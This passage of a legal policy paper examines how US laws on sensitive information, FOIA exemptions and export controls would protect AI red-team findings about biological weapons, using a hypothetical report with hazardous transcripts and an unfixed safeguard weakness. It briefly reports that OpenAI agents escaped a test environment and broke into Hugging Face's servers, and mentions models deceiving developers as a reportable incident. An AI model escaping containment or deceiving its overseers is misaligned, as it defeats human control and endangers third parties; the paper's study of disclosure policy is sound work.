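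A finding from these tests could therefore end up in the files of several agencies, in classified and unclassified versions. Neither announcement states how the agencies must protect it, how long the center must keep results confidential, whether a developer can veto publication, or what happens after a leak.

The first announcement refers to "a range of risk areas" and the second to "national security-related capabilities and risks", but neither mentions biology. But when the Commerce Department renamed the center in June 2025, it told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so at least some of the 40 evaluations probably produced biological findings.

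The agreements cannot override FOIA, because an agency can't exempt a record by contract. If someone requested a biological finding, the Commerce Department would probably rely first on Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. Exemption 4 should protect a report that the developer wrote and kept confidential, but it would work less well for a transcript that government testers produced by questioning the model, since the exemption covers information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government.

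An older law on federal laboratories might fill part of that gap. It applies to work done under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and a company. The laboratory may withhold results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had the company supplied them. NIST often uses such contracts, but it has not said in its announcements whether the testing agreements are of this kind. Even if they are, the law would protect a biological result only if it qualified as commercially confidential, however dangerous it was.

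The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. A government tester who leaked a transcript from a freely downloadable model might not have broken the Act, because the transcript might not count as such information.

### The center stops publishing

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report, based on several unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of what leading models can do. Five months later, an Associated Press (AP) story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), stated that the center had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped. The White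 House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

The center has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

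Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings on matters such as bioweapons to please the AI industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the center more influence and money. The SSI program's record gives the critics some support, since senior TSA officials overruled their own specialists about what the public could see.

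The new arrangement could also make some records harder to request. FOIA covers several offices in the Executive Office of the President, but not the president's immediate staff or units that only advise the president. The Commerce Department's own copies would still be subject to FOIA requests, even if the center's staff also sent copies elsewhere.

Stopping publication does not exempt an evaluation from FOIA, though few people will request a report they do not know exists. The halt also seems to apply equally to every layer of a report, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's tiers would make public at least an outline of most biological tests.

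### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit that later sued over the order's implementation, summarizes its main provisions. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create two things:

- **A classified benchmarking process.** The government uses it to set the threshold at which an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define.
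- **A voluntary framework for developers.** A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before anyone else receives it. The framework also provides for the selection of "trusted partners" who get the model before the public does.

The benchmark concerns hacking. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the order explicitly classifies the process for assessing advanced cyber capabilities. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the benchmark as measuring danger "specifically in the cybersecurity domain", and Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) describes the framework similarly. None of the three mentions biological findings.

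If only hacking ability makes a model "covered", a model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at virology might never enter the review. A model that enters because of its hacking skills could still give biological answers during those 30 days, and the public cannot tell whether the framework's confidentiality rules would apply to those answers.

Axios expected the framework to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The White House finished it by the start of August and discussed it with companies in staff-level meetings, but did not publish it, which the order does not require. According to Protect Democracy, an unnamed White House official told reporters on August 3 that the government would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified.

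The framework's text was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for biological testing because the center's 2024 agreements relied on close cooperation with British testers.

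#### How voluntary is it?

The order states that it creates no mandatory license. Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have created one, because it invokes no statute that would allow this. The lack of a statute also limits the order's power to protect records, because Exemption 3 requires a statute and the order cannot serve as one.

Companies may still feel they have little choice about taking part. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide within ninety minutes, and the bureau had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. At first, only trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and the government did not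 publish their names. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30.

The question has legal as well as political consequences. Protections for voluntary submissions, such as PCII, usually apply only if the government did not compel the submission. A company that submits a biological report because it fears another such directive has probably still done so voluntarily in the legal sense, but a requester would have some grounds to argue otherwise.

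### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had announced in July under the same order. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or any test results.

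Protect Democracy wanted a fast answer because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the rules might apply to several more models before ONCD finished an ordinary request. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. Protect Democracy filed *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* in the federal district court in Washington on September 1.

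To argue for openness, the complaint cites a recent accident. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and two independent organizations published their own analysis based on some 1,300 transcripts of AI agents at work. Protect Democracy argues that safety research depends on such publication, and that outside evaluators can't tell whether the government's secret review tests for the same failure.

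The comparison works better for rules than for biological results. OpenAI could explain how its agents had escaped and then fix the vulnerability, but a transcript with usable instructions for a pathogen would remain dangerous after the company repaired the model. An outline of which tests the government runs would help an attacker very little, and biosecurity researchers could use it to see what nobody is testing.

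#### The first release and the refusal

OSTP released the first records, totaling 132 pages, within two weeks of the lawsuit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that almost everything of substance was redacted. The pages showed little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

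On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms AI companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides.

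ONCD refused the request on October 30 in a letter that answered for all four agencies. With the letter came a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and names the exemption the agency relies on. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which sets out the index's contents, reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

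| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

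The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. The government also said that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

#### How strong are the claims?

The four exemptions fit some of these records much better than others. A draft order with lawyers' comments is a standard example of what Exemption 5 protects. The exemption fits the framework less well, because the framework was finished and the government had shown it to companies. The letter also cites the presidential communications privilege, which can protect finished documents, but sharing a document with outsiders usually weakens the claim.

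The government has a reasonable argument for withholding the list of trusted partners under Exemption 4. It says it derived the list from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD for national security purposes. Customer lists are ordinary commercial information that competitors would like to see. The counterargument is that government approval of a partner is an official decision, which the public has more reason to know about than a private sale.

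The use of Exemption 1 is puzzling because it covers only classified records, and an official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified on August 3. Agencies can classify a record after someone has requested it, so the official's description and the exemption claim could both have been correct when made. But classified information may normally be shared only with people who have clearances, and only over approved systems, and the government had shared the framework with companies and written to them about the partners. The letter warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that does not quite match any of the three levels in the executive order on classification.

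The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This claim matters most to anyone who hopes to protect biological findings without classifying them, because it tests how far an agency can extend a law about cyber threats to AI testing in general. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claims by November 6.

### The 2015 cyber information-sharing law

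Congress passed the 2015 law to encourage companies to share information about attacks on their computers with the government and each other. In return, the law offers them protections much like PCII's. A company that shares information in the prescribed way is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, does not break antitrust law by exchanging it with competitors, and keeps any trade secret protection or legal privilege. The government may not use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities, though it may use it to inform rules on computer security.

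The law has an unusually firm secrecy provision, which exempts shared information from FOIA and from state and local records laws and requires agencies to withhold it "without discretion". The law is therefore plainly an Exemption 3 statute.

But the provision covers only two kinds of information, and only if somebody shared it with the government under the law. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat to computer systems, such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an attack has caused. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces such a threat.

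On that reading, the government's use of the law looks weak for most of the 30 records. A framework setting out how companies work with the government is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure, although a few passages might describe one. A list of approved customers seems to fit the definition even less. The government may have fuller arguments than would fit in a short index, and judges often defer to it on national security, but they do not usually defer to it on what a FOIA statute means.

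Biological findings would have the same problem. A tester might find a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, then record the model's advice about a virus. The prompt may not count as a method of defeating a security control, because the law defines security controls as protections for an information system and the information in it, and a filter that refuses biology questions protects people outside the system. A court might still accept the prompt, particularly if the same trick also let an attacker take over the model or steal data. The advice about the virus would almost certainly not be covered, because it describes no threat to a computer.

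The law mentions weapons of mass destruction only when listing the purposes for which the government may use information it has received. If a company reports that hackers have broken into a laboratory's computers, officials may use the report to prevent a biological attack. That permission does not extend the law's secrecy provision to biological information that was never a threat indicator.

#### Expiry dates

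The law first lapsed at the end of September 2025, for about six weeks. Congress has since extended it twice, most recently through September 30, 2026.

In August 2026 the Senate passed a temporary spending bill that would extend the protections to December 11. The House's bill, which funded the government until December 4, did not extend them. Either way, a company deciding in the autumn whether to share information could count on the law for only a few weeks at a time. When GOLD EAGLE began, a senior administration official had acknowledged that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

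These deadlines probably do not decide the lawsuit, because the law's savings clause continues its protections for information shared before it expired. The latest of the 30 records is dated September 17, when the law was still in force, so any part of the records that qualified would stay protected.

The savings clause makes the law better drafted than CFATS, whose expiry left CISA looking for another legal basis to protect the plants' old filings. But the clause doesn't protect new information. A developer that found a dangerous flaw during a lapse would have to choose between reporting it without the law's protection and waiting for Congress to act.

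### California and New York

State law deals with biological risk more directly than the federal arrangements. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon, if that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

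The law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The developer must also report certain serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company.

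#### Redactions and confidential filings

Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. FOIA has no general exemption for public safety, but a developer in California can redact a dangerous biological finding on that ground alone.

SB 53 also limits this power. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and investigators can later check whether the reason was honest. TSA had no comparable duty to explain why it blacked out sentences in the airport audits.

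The summaries of internal risks and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may pass incident reports on to the federal government, but must first seriously consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The state exemption would not cover the federal copy of a report, because a state legislature cannot create exceptions to FOIA. The federal agency would need a FOIA exemption to withhold it.

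A biological red-team report would mostly fall outside this confidential channel. Reportable incidents involve actual harm, loss of control of a model, theft of a model that leads to death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A test showing that a model could help an attacker usually doesn't qualify. Its main results should appear in the public summary when the developer releases the model, while the developer keeps the transcripts.

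New York's RAISE Act took a slightly different approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish their safety plans with suitable redactions, but let state officials request copies with only the redactions that federal law required. This would have let officials check a company's redactions better than they could by reading its explanation of them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

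### Tests outside these arrangements

Some biological findings never pass through a government testing program. For example, experts have given The New York Times transcripts of chatbots answering questions about biology. What such experts may disclose depends mainly on how they came to run the tests. Experts hired by a developer would normally have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the company could sue them for breaking it. Those who questioned a public chatbot on their own would have no such agreement, and they would owe the government no duty of secrecy unless the material was classified or some other law covered its contents.

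CUI rules would not cover the transcripts, since nobody created them for an agency, and they would not bind the newspaper either. If its editors removed the dangerous details before publication, that would be an editorial choice, as it would have been if *Science* and *Nature* had agreed to shorten the bird flu papers.

GAO, which has also tested chatbots, works for Congress, so neither FOIA nor the CUI regulation binds it directly, although it has its own disclosure rules. A federal statute requires GAO to protect the confidentiality of records it gets from an agency to the same degree as that agency must. This requirement doesn't cover answers that GAO's own staff obtained from a public chatbot, so GAO would have to decide for itself which parts were too dangerous to publish.

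## One biological red-team report tested against each regime

Congress wrote none of these laws with AI models in mind, so this section applies each of them to the same hypothetical red-team report to see what they would protect.

An AI developer tests a new model that it plans to sell by subscription. No agency ordered the tests or paid for them. The developer sends the results to the Commerce Department's AI testing center and asks for confidentiality, and the center promises to keep the report private as far as the law allows. The report has five parts:

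1. a headline rating of how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon;
2. the test method, including the questions, the scoring and the techniques for getting the most out of the model;
3. a threat scenario, which biosecurity specialists wrote before the tests, about one kind of attacker and the points at which that attacker would need help;
4. transcripts of hazardous answers;
5. a weakness in the model's safeguards that the developer has not yet repaired.

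The developer will publish the rating when it releases the model, but wants to keep everything else private. A virologist at a state university helped with the tests and has a copy of the report at work. Several of the developer's engineers are foreign nationals.

### Controlled Unclassified Information

In the CUI registry, the General Proprietary Business Information category would probably cover the test method, and Information Systems Vulnerability Information might cover the safeguard weakness. No category seems to fit the rating or the threat scenario.

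The transcripts might qualify as Export Controlled. Just Security argues that export rules already apply to an AI model's output, because the rules define controlled information by what it is needed for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. A transcript with information needed to produce a listed pathogen could therefore be controlled in the same way as a company's confidential laboratory protocol, though one that was alarming but vague might not be.

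The mark would have little effect outside the government. It would not apply to the developer's or the virologist's copy, because neither came from an agency. A FOIA requester could get any marked passage that no exemption covered, and anyone could ask the university for its copy under the state's records law. An employee who leaked the report would risk discipline at work. The center should lift the controls on the description of the weakness once the developer has fixed it, but could keep them on the transcripts.

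CUI rules also leave the government free to regulate on the basis of the report. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted two Anthropic models with an "is informed" letter, which the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes as an informal tool for imposing license requirements on particular exporters and products. The center could forward the developer's report to BIS, and the transcripts would be good evidence for another such letter. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the government's pre-release reviews are when export controls can follow, and a developer with bad results has an obvious reason to ask the same question before sending them.

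### Sensitive Security Information and Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information

SSI could cover the threat scenario only if the scenario described an attack on transport and TSA had obtained it as part of its security work. A copy in the Commerce Department's files would not be enough. SSI would not cover the other four parts because they have nothing to do with transport security.

If TSA did accept the scenario as SSI, it could refuse FOIA requests for it for at least three years, and a state agency that received the scenario from TSA would have to refer records requests for it to TSA. TSA could use the scenario to write new security rules. A leaker would risk a civil fine or dismissal, though a federal employee might have the same whistleblower defense as Robert MacLean. The developer could probably still do as it liked with its own copy, because it is not a transport business and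 did not get the scenario from TSA.

CVI would cover none of the report, because it concerns chemical plants and the program behind it has lapsed.

### Critical infrastructure and the AI model

PCII would give the developer most of what it wants, but the developer sent its report to the testing center, and the PCII regulation (Part 29) protects only information that reaches CISA's PCII office or a designee. CISA could appoint a designee at the center. The eCFR text also accepts "indirect" submissions, so the center might be able to forward the report with the developer's express request for protection. Forwarding it would probably not protect the copy the center already had.

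It is harder to decide whether the contents qualify. The 2002 Act, in the U.S. Code's *Critical Infrastructure Information*, covers information "related to the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems". The developer must therefore identify specific critical infrastructure or a protected system and show that the report's findings concern its security.

Critical infrastructure can be "physical or virtual", but its "incapacity or destruction" must have a debilitating effect on the country. The developer could argue that a leading AI model is a virtual asset on which banks, hospitals and government offices depend, but the country can usually do without any one model. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two restricted models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time, and that a Chinese laboratory released a freely downloadable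 model the next day. The country managed without general access to Anthropic's models until BIS lifted the controls at the end of the month. A model that had run part of the power grid for several years would be harder to replace.

The definition of a protected system in the U.S. Code gives the developer a better argument. The first half requires some effect, even an indirect one, on whether a critical facility can function. The second half includes any computer-based system, and mentions a "software program" and "processing instructions". The second half seems only to give examples of the first, so a software program such as an AI model counts only if it affects a critical facility. If the second half applied on its own, every AI model would be a protected system, but so would every video game. The narrower reading would still cover the developer's model if, for example, a water company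 used it to manage its pumps, because the model would then affect a critical facility at least indirectly.

The findings must also concern the model's security, and the Act's wording gives the developer some support on this point. The Act covers a system's ability to resist attack or "compromise", including "security testing" and "risk evaluation", which comes close to describing red-teaming. Such attacks include misuse of communications and data systems that "threatens public health or safety". Someone who tricks a model into giving advice on a pathogen has arguably misused a computer system in this way.

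The opposing reading starts from the Act's focus on attacks on infrastructure and protected systems. A model that gives a dangerous answer keeps working, and so do the water company's pumps. The answer endangers people who may have no connection with either. On this reading, the words about public health describe a possible result of an attack on a vital system, so such a system must still be the target.

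The opposing reading is stronger for the transcripts and the rating, which concern what the model can do to others. The safeguard weakness is a closer case, because the trick that unlocks biology answers might also let an attacker manipulate the water company's model. The developer would need evidence of that, and the argument would fail for a chatbot that no critical facility used.

#### Laboratories and other targets

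A threat scenario might involve a biology laboratory, perhaps because the attacker plans to steal from it. Whether the laboratory is critical infrastructure depends on how one reads the same definition, which covers assets whose loss would do debilitating harm to public health, among other interests. Losing a factory that makes most of the country's supply of a vaccine might well do such harm, but losing a university laboratory that stores pathogens would mostly hurt the university. A broad reading would include any laboratory that holds dangerous agents, because an escaped pathogen could do debilitating harm, but that harm would come from the escape rather than from the loss of the laboratory.

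The second reading fits the words "incapacity or destruction" better. Even the broad reading would cover only passages about how an attacker might get into the laboratory, because instructions that would work in any laboratory do not concern the security of a particular one.

A scenario about another vital target, such as a hospital network, would be more likely to qualify, since the Act covers "potential" and "threatened" attacks. If the attacker meant to infect the general public, the developer would have to argue that an epidemic is an attack on the health system. That argument has some basis, because an epidemic can overwhelm hospitals, but it would also make almost any crime with mass casualties an attack on infrastructure.

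Part 29 gives the developer a way to protect more of the report, because PCII includes material "reasonably necessary to explain" the protected information, put it in context or describe its importance. If CISA accepted the safeguard weakness as PCII, the developer could argue that the transcripts show why it matters. But the Act has no such clause, and a FOIA requester could argue that a regulation cannot exempt more than the statute does.

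#### What PCII status would change

The developer would risk little by asking, because the report would be protected during the review and the developer could get it back if CISA rejected it.

If CISA accepted parts of the report, no one could use FOIA or a state records law to get those parts from a government that had received them through the program. But *County of Santa Clara* held that the federal ban did not apply to a county's own copy. An archived Department of Homeland Security (DHS) page, *Using & Disseminating PCII*, similarly says that when state bodies submit information, people can still request the originals and regulators can still use them. The virologist's university did not submit the report, so it would have no better claim to protection for its copy. The developer could still publish its own copy.

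BIS could not use the PCII copy to justify an "is informed" letter unless the developer and the program's manager both agreed in writing. Pressure from BIS would not make the submission involuntary either, because under the Act, a submission is involuntary only if DHS used its own legal powers to compel it. The developer would have to be careful about sending the report to BIS with an export license application, though. DHS applies the Act's exclusion for licensing material only to its own decisions, but a requester could argue that it also covers material submitted to BIS for a license.

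A federal employee who knowingly leaked the protected parts could go to prison for up to a year. Protection would normally last until the developer gave it up, even if the developer had fixed the weakness within a week.

### Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader*

If no special regime applies, the center must rely mainly on Exemption 4. The developer wrote the report, so the information clearly came from someone outside the government, but it is less clear that all of it is both confidential and commercial.

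The Supreme Court redefined "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the food-stamp program received in benefits. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that, since 1974, courts had generally protected such information only if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain information or would cause its owner substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court found no basis in the statute for the competitive-harm test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy.

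The Court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice still advises agencies to consider it, and says it can be express or implied. The center's promise should provide enough assurance for the invented report. If the center had instead announced that it would publish whatever developers sent, the report would have lost its confidential status when the center received it.

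The ruling changed little for voluntary reports, because the federal appeals court in Washington had since 1992 protected commercial information that companies volunteered and did not customarily publish. Four of the five parts of the invented report should pass either test, but the rating would fail both, at least after the developer published it.

#### Whether a public hazard is commercial

*Argus Leader* did not interpret the word "commercial", and two appeals courts have since read it fairly strictly. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice*, the Bureau of Prisons had refused to name the companies that supplied and tested pentobarbital for executions, because publicity could lead to harassment and lost business. Pillard (2023), writing for the appeals court in Washington, held that such consequences were not enough. The information had to be commercial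 "in and of itself", meaning it must pertain to the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. The Bureau also could not rely on its own difficulty in finding suppliers, because the exemption does not directly protect the government from the effects of disclosure.

In 2024 the trial court held that the companies' names were commercial on other grounds, because they revealed that the companies had sold something to the government, according to the Department of Justice's *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ*.

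A second appeals court ruled against the government on reports about the job categories, race and sex of federal contractors' workers. Johnstone (2025), in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, wrote that information is commercial if it was made to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. One contractor sold security guards' time, so the number of guards it employed affected how much it could sell. Johnstone considered that connection too weak to make the reports commercial, because they did not give the guards' schedules or wages.

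Under these rulings, information is not commercial just because it describes a hazard to the public. The center could not use Exemption 4 to withhold a transcript on the ground that a terrorist might use it. But information about the hazards of a company's product often is commercial. Pillard cites a decision that treated medical device makers' safety data as commercial, and another, later vacated on other grounds, about safety reports on nuclear plants. The developer sells access to its model, the transcripts record how the model behaves, and the safeguard weakness is a defect in the product. That looks like a good argument for withholding both the transcripts and the information about the weakness.

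A requester could argue that the dangerous part of a transcript is the biology, which has no bearing on sales or profits. The developer does not sell those answers, since its safeguards are meant to block them. If a judge agreed, the center might have to remove the details about the product and release the biology, because FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts of a record. A judge would more likely treat the whole transcript as product safety data, but none of the cases that Pillard and Johnstone discuss involved a product whose safety record was a set of dangerous instructions.

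The threat scenario is harder to defend as commercial. The specialists wrote it before the tests, and it concerns attackers more than the product. It resembles the research designs in a scientist's grant application, which the Washington court held in 1974 were not commercial. The developer could argue that the scenario shaped the tests and so affected what it eventually sold, but Johnstone rejected a similarly indirect argument about security guards.

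The test method should qualify as commercial if the developer uses it to prepare products for sale. It might also be a trade secret, which Exemption 4 protects separately, but the Washington court defines trade secrets narrowly, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*.

#### A protection that belongs to the company

In the workforce case, the Labor Department told the contractors about the requests and invited objections. It released the reports of every contractor that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports submitted by 4,141 contractors that did. The center would probably consult the developer in the same way. If the developer had gone out of business or no longer cared, the center would find it much harder to show that the transcripts were still confidential, although they would be just as dangerous.

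Exemption 4 also does not stop the developer from publishing its own copy or the government from regulating on the basis of the report. It does not apply to state governments, so state law would govern the university's copy and any copy the center sent to a state. A federal employee who leaked the commercial parts could face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. The exemption has no expiry date and normally lasts as long as the developer keeps the information private.

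### Engineers who are foreign nationals

Export rules restrict the developer's own copy of the report, which none of the regimes above would clearly do. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, such a release counts as an export to the person's country or countries of nationality. US permanent residents and "protected individuals" are exempt.

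*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) identifies two sets of rules that could apply to the transcripts. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover confidential information about how to produce certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover information about biological agents designed or modified for military use.

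Suppose one of the developer's engineers is a Canadian on a work visa. If a transcript falls under the Commerce rules, she can often read it without a license, because Canada is in the Australia Group, whose 43 member countries cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. A colleague from a country outside the group would probably need a license. If the transcript falls under the State Department's rules, both would need government authorization, because the exemption for Canada in those rules excludes biological agents.

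A first license or authorization can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests within weeks. The developer could apply for one that lasts several years, but that would not help with the weakness it has just found. It might therefore show the transcripts only to US citizens and permanent residents. That could exclude the engineer who knows most about the failed safeguard, even though export rules would let a citizen in the marketing department read every transcript.

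The other parts of the report should cause less trouble. The rating contains no technical information about pathogens. The developer could probably describe the safeguard weakness to its foreign engineers without the biology, although that would make a repair harder to test. How much trouble the method and the scenario cause would depend on how much biological detail they contain.

OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for a general authorization so that companies would not need individual licenses. But the controls also give developers a reason to test models carefully before release. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a developer could be responsible for a deemed export if its public model gave controlled information to a foreign user.

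BIS may have made the problem larger in June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS's letter treated remote access to a model as a controlled release. BIS had said in three earlier opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. If the letter's approach spread to other models, a foreign tester might need a license to query the model, even before anyone wrote a report.

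Export rules are a poor substitute for a secrecy law because they cover conversations with some foreign colleagues but do not stop the developer from showing a transcript to Americans. The Commerce rules also exclude published information, so they might not prevent the developer from posting the transcript on its website.

### The results

The first five rows of the table show whether each regime would cover each part of the invented report. The remaining rows apply only to covered parts. A dash means no part could qualify.

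| | CUI | SSI | CVI | PCII | Exemption 4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rating | No | No | No | Unlikely | No, once published |
| Test method | Probably | No | No | Unlikely | Probably |
| Threat scenario | No | Only if it concerns transport | No | Only if it has a vital target | Unlikely |
| Transcripts | If export-controlled | No | No | Unlikely | Probably, but untested |
| Safeguard weakness | Possibly | No | No | Possibly, if a critical facility uses the model | Probably |
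| Is the developer's copy bound? | No | Probably not | – | No, but litigants may not use it directly in civil suits | No |
| Can a FOIA requester get it? | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Not for at least three years | – | No | No |
| Can a state-records requester get a copy that the agency gave a state? | State law decides | Not unless TSA clears it | – | No | State law decides |
| May the government regulate on it? | Yes | Yes | – | Not without written consent | Yes |
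| What does a federal leaker risk? | Discipline | Civil fine or dismissal | – | Up to a year in prison, and dismissal | Prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act |
| When does protection end? | When the reason for it has gone | After three years, on request, unless the Secretary extends it | – | Normally when the developer asks | When the developer stops keeping it private |

The rating has the least legal protection, but the developer intends to publish it. Of the four parts the developer wants to keep private, the threat scenario has the weakest protection. The laws protect particular facilities and systems, or business secrets, while this scenario is mainly about a person, what that person can't do alone, and where help would matter. Unless the attacker chooses an airport or a hospital network, the scenario falls outside SSI and probably outside PCII, and its connection to the developer's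 sales is too weak to fit Exemption 4 comfortably. The center's best argument might be that it cannot reasonably separate the scenario from the test method. That would work only if the specialists had mixed the two together, and a well-organized report would keep them separate.

The transcripts would usually do more harm if disclosed, but they are somewhat better protected because they record the behavior of a model the developer sells. That extra protection might disappear if the virologist had obtained the same answers from a freely downloadable model, and the center might then have to give the transcripts to anyone who asked.

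## Which features carry over to AI biological findings

None of the four regimes would protect the hypothetical report well, but Congress could borrow some of their rules for a law on AI findings. That law would have to protect a finding because it is dangerous, whether or not it has commercial value or concerns a vital facility. Experience at airports, chemical plants and infrastructure companies suggests which rules to borrow and what drawbacks each would have.

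### Rules worth borrowing

The ban on disclosure should be in the statute. TSA lost its case against the air marshal Robert MacLean because only its regulations prohibited his disclosure. The PCII statute, by contrast, states both the offense and the penalty. The statute should also require agencies to refuse FOIA requests for protected findings, because a CUI marking cannot impose that requirement.

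Whistleblowers would bear most of the burden. A federal employee who believed an agency was ignoring a dangerous model could no longer rely on MacLean's defense, so the law would have to offer another route. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) point out that existing government hotlines do not normally have AI experts on staff, and they want a separate channel to officials who know what to look for. Company employees would need protection too. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of what outsiders know about developers' practices comes from what the developers chose or were required to disclose, so an insider may be the only other source.

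The definition of a protected finding should be narrow and have no catch-all. TSA's list of SSI ends with a category for "other information", and its staff often disagreed about the more specific categories. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought current definitions of dangerous AI capabilities were too vague. A company unsure what counts may report too much to avoid liability, or too little for fear that the legal protections will not cover its report.

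A published list of topics would be more precise. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, has built something similar for its own use. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 249 prompts that a model should refuse for everyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones that it should always answer. SecureBio uses the first two sets as one guide to what it leaves out of its public reports.

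Any list will miss some dangers, though. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a capability's risk depends on its context. Its example is protein design, which may be a moderate risk in isolation but a higher one when the user can also order synthetic DNA. Experts would have to keep updating the list, and some findings would go unprotected until they did.

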